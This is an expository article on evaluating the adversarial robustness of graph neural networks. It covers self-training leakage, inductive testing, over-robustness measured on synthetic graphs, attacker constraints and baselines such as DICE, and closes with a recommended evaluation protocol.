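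Real defences do not store the graph so openly, but Gosch and colleagues found a subtler leak in the method of Xu and colleagues, which combined adversarial training with self-training. In self-training, a first model predicts labels for all unlabelled nodes on the clean graph, and a second model trains on these predictions as if they were true. The second model therefore learns the first model's predictions for the test nodes before any attack. Gosch and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a GCN, with PGD changing 10% of Cora's edges. Self-training accounted for most of the gain, and adversarial training without it could even lower accuracy under attack.

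A more flexible model exploited the leak almost fully. GPRGNN first computes a matrix H from each node's own features and then combines it over the graph with learned coefficients $\gamma_k$:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat A^k H\Big).$$

GPRGNN ignores the links if only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero. After self-training and adversarial training with a budget of 100% of the edges, its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks. It had learned to behave like a network that ignores links and has memorised which features go with which predicted label.

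The remedy is an inductive test. Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the graph before training and added them back only for the evaluation. They used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 per class for validation, and drew 10% of all nodes as a test set with the same mix of classes. A model can't memorise the neighbourhoods of nodes that it has never seen. Under PR-BCD on Cora, accuracy was then:

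| Model | Clean | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 79.9% | 59.1% | 44.1% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 81.8% | 64.3% | 52.0% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 79.9% | 71.9% | 66.3% |

Adversarial training still helped a great deal, but the apparent perfection was gone. Each attack in the table used the tested model's own gradient.

The setting can also change the ranking of attacks. On Cora-ML at a 20% budget, for example, EvA's lead over PR-BCD disappeared when the GCN's training graph included the test nodes. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark is entirely transductive, so defences that use unlabelled nodes in training, such as GRAND, had access to the clean neighbourhoods of the nodes under attack. The benchmark has no inductive version to measure how much this helped them.

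Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to test-time attacks matters most where the graph changes naturally, because an attacker can hide edits among the genuine changes. If the graph is a fixed snapshot, the model's owner can keep the original graph, and poisoning is the more relevant threat.

### Does the right answer survive the attack?

Most attack studies assume that changes within a small budget don't alter a node's correct class. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues tested this assumption on synthetic graphs, where the rules that generate the data determine each node's most likely class.

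Each node belongs to one of two classes at random. Its features come from a bell-shaped distribution around its class's centre, and the distance between the centres is K standard deviations. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p = 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability q = 0.15%. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node therefore has on average about three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, much as on Cora. The best possible classifier for such a graph simply picks the more probable class. With $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the number of neighbours in each class, x for the node's features, ±μ for the two centres and σ for the standard deviation, the log-odds for the first class are approximately

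$$(n_+ - n_-)\,\ln\frac pq + \frac{2\,\mu\cdot x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here ln(p/q) is about 1.44, so each neighbour adds 1.44 to the log-odds of its own class. For K = 1, the features of a typical node add only about 0.5. A node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other therefore has log-odds of 3.4. Deleting an edge to its own class or adding one to the other class lowers this by 1.44. Two such edits reduce the log-odds to 0.5, and a third makes them −0.9. Even a classifier with perfect knowledge of the rules would then choose the other class, so there is no good reason to call a GNN fragile for doing the same.

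Gosch and colleagues linked new test nodes to a given number of nodes of the other class and measured how often this changed the test nodes' most likely class.

| Edges added | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 9.8% |
| As many as the node has | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 9.0% |
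| Two more than the node has | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 24.8% |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 97.5% |

The problem is serious when the links matter and shrinks as the features become sufficient on their own. The 2026 benchmark's budgets of up to five edges per target are well within the range where it appears.

Gosch and colleagues prove that the quickest way to change a node's most likely class in these graphs, and so the right answer, is to delete edges within its class and add edges to the other class, and that it makes no difference which ones. DICE follows this rule, so although it is a weak attack on a GCN, no attack changes the right answer with fewer edits. A gradient attack that misleads a model with one well-chosen edge leaves the right answer intact far more often than DICE does when it needs five. The five-edge success is therefore weaker evidence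 of a flaw in the model.

The effect could matter even at the small budgets of global attacks. For 253 randomly placed flips on Cora, the rates for K = 1 imply a new most likely class for about 1.8% of nodes. The true figure is probably lower for DICE, because DICE spreads its additions over the six wrong classes. But DICE raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora by only 0.7 points in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so some of that increase may not have been a failure of the model.

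The opposite mistake is to reward a model for not reacting. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. They measure this as

$$R^{over} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)},$$

where R(f) is the number of edits that model f withstands, relative to the node's degree and averaged over nodes, and R(f, g) counts only the edits up to the point where the best classifier g changes its answer. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness when the attack linked the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack the figure was 11.4%. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known training labels along the edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

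Over-robustness also affects comparisons between models. Under strong attacks, ranking the models by ordinary robustness gave the same order as ranking them by the corrected measure, but under weak attacks the order could change significantly. A robustness ranking based on DICE alone may therefore place models higher for ignoring links they should use.

On real graphs nobody knows the best classifier, so evidence of over-robustness is indirect. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked each target to similar nodes, all from one wrong class. Among papers that started with one link, the median paper kept its predicted topic after gaining more than ten such links. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant quarter of nodes are over-robust.

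The synthetic test defines the right answer as the most likely class given the altered data, which is not the same as the node's true class. One can object that false citations don't change a real paper's topic, and that a fraudster who befriends honest people is still a fraudster. A bank still loses money to an attack that would have fooled the best possible classifier. But that failure reflects a limit on what can be inferred from the data, and no change to the GNN would fix it. The distinction between this limit and a flaw in the model matters whenever a study uses attack success to compare models or to claim that GNNs are fragile.

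### Limits on what the attacker may change

Several proposals try to keep attacks realistic by adding constraints to the budget. LR-BCD limits the changes at each node, usually to half its degree, because a global attack can otherwise rewire whole neighbourhoods. Gosch and colleagues found a second reason for these limits in adversarial training. On a small social network of a karate club, a GPRGNN trained against attacks without per-node limits learned to ignore the links almost entirely. With the limits, it became robust and still used the links.

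In a global attack, per-node limits affect gradient attacks more than DICE, because DICE rarely changes the same node twice. A comparison without such limits includes whatever advantage PGD gains from completely rewiring a few neighbourhoods. However, the limits have the serious drawback of ruling out any change to nodes with one link. Attacks on Cora succeeded against these nodes 88% of the time, and a real attacker could easily add a link to them.

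The limits also don't guarantee that a node's most likely class stays the same. In the synthetic graphs with K = 1, the typical node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other has a limit of two edits and keeps its most likely class. A node with three neighbours of its own class and two of the other has the same limit but starts with log-odds of only about 1.9, so two edits can change its most likely class.

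Other constraints, such as Nettack's test on node degrees, preserve a statistic of the graph. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* objects that almost any amount of damage to the graph can leave such a statistic unchanged. For example, repeatedly swapping the ends of two randomly chosen edges eventually rewires the entire graph without changing any node's degree.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, propose a limit on homophily instead. Their attackers add new nodes to the graph and do not know all the labels, so the measure uses features. The homophily of node u is the cosine similarity between its own features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

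$$h_u = \text{sim}\Big(\sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\; X_u\Big).$$

If features identify the class exactly and all neighbours have the same degree, a node with three neighbours of its own class has a homophily of 1. Adding one neighbour from another class lowers it to 0.95, adding two from that class lowers it to 0.83, and adding five lowers it to 0.51.

Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified GNN, that adding nodes can do at least as much damage as adding edges, even on a smaller budget. But when PGD optimises a new node's features, the node becomes less similar to its target. A defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can then make the injection attack weaker than the edge attack it was derived from. They therefore add a penalty to the attack's objective for shifting the graph's homophily. In tests with 38 defended models on six datasets, attacks with this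 penalty got past the defences that delete such edges and were stronger than earlier injection attacks.

The penalty is worth using because it tests defences harder, but it is less convincing as a guarantee that an attack is valid. The synthetic-graph study linked targets to the most similar nodes of the other class, which disturbs feature similarity as little as a cross-class edge can. These edits changed the most likely class just as often as DICE's did, so an attack can be hard to detect and still change a node's correct class. The penalty also assumes that neighbours normally resemble each other, so it has little meaning on graphs such as Squirrel. The evidence for it comes from attacks that add nodes, and Chen and colleagues found that edge edits disturbed homophily only slightly.

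A class-based homophily limit would forbid most DICE edits, because they lower class homophily. A gradient attack would then have no DICE baseline for comparison.

### Leaving out the simple rules

Some comparisons leave out simple baselines. The 2026 benchmark omits DICE, and Ngo and colleagues point out that the original PR-BCD paper did not compare its attack with Nettack or FGA even on small graphs, because it focused on large ones. Omitting DICE because stronger attacks have already beaten it elsewhere is reasonable for an undefended GCN on Cora, attacked with its own gradient, but not for a new graph, architecture or defence. DICE did more damage than two gradient-based poisoning attacks on Polblogs, and L1D-RND beat every optimised attack in most of the tests on GRAND.

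Simple rules also help to explain why an attack works. Fang and colleagues score a possible edge between a target u and another node v by

$$LN(u,v) = \frac{DIS(u,v)}{\sqrt{(|N_u|+1)(|N_v|+1)}},$$

where $|N_u|$ and $|N_v|$ count each node's neighbours and the node itself, and DIS is the cross-entropy between the model's outputs for the two nodes. The score favours dissimilar nodes with few links. Adding edges to random nodes of other classes, as DICE does, is a natural control, because it keeps the difference in class and drops the rest of the formula. Any lead over that control measures what the degrees and the model's outputs contribute.

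### A short protocol

These findings suggest the following procedure for a test-time robustness study:

1. Remove the test nodes from the graph before training. If the application has a fixed graph, test poisoning instead.
2. Use at least five splits and publish them. Tune the victim and the surrogate on each, using clean validation data, and report the starting weights and the number of epochs.
3. Choose the targets before running any attack, use the same ones for all attacks, and report separate rates for random, low-degree and high-degree nodes.
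4. Give heuristics and gradient attacks the same labels and the same budget.
5. Run DICE, L1D-RND and a strong gradient attack in every setting, and add an adaptive attack if the model has a defence.
6. Report the number of edits relative to each target's degree, with and without a per-node limit.
7. Compare accuracy under attack with that of a network that ignores the links.
8. Repeat the attacks on a synthetic graph with known rules and count how often the most likely class changes.
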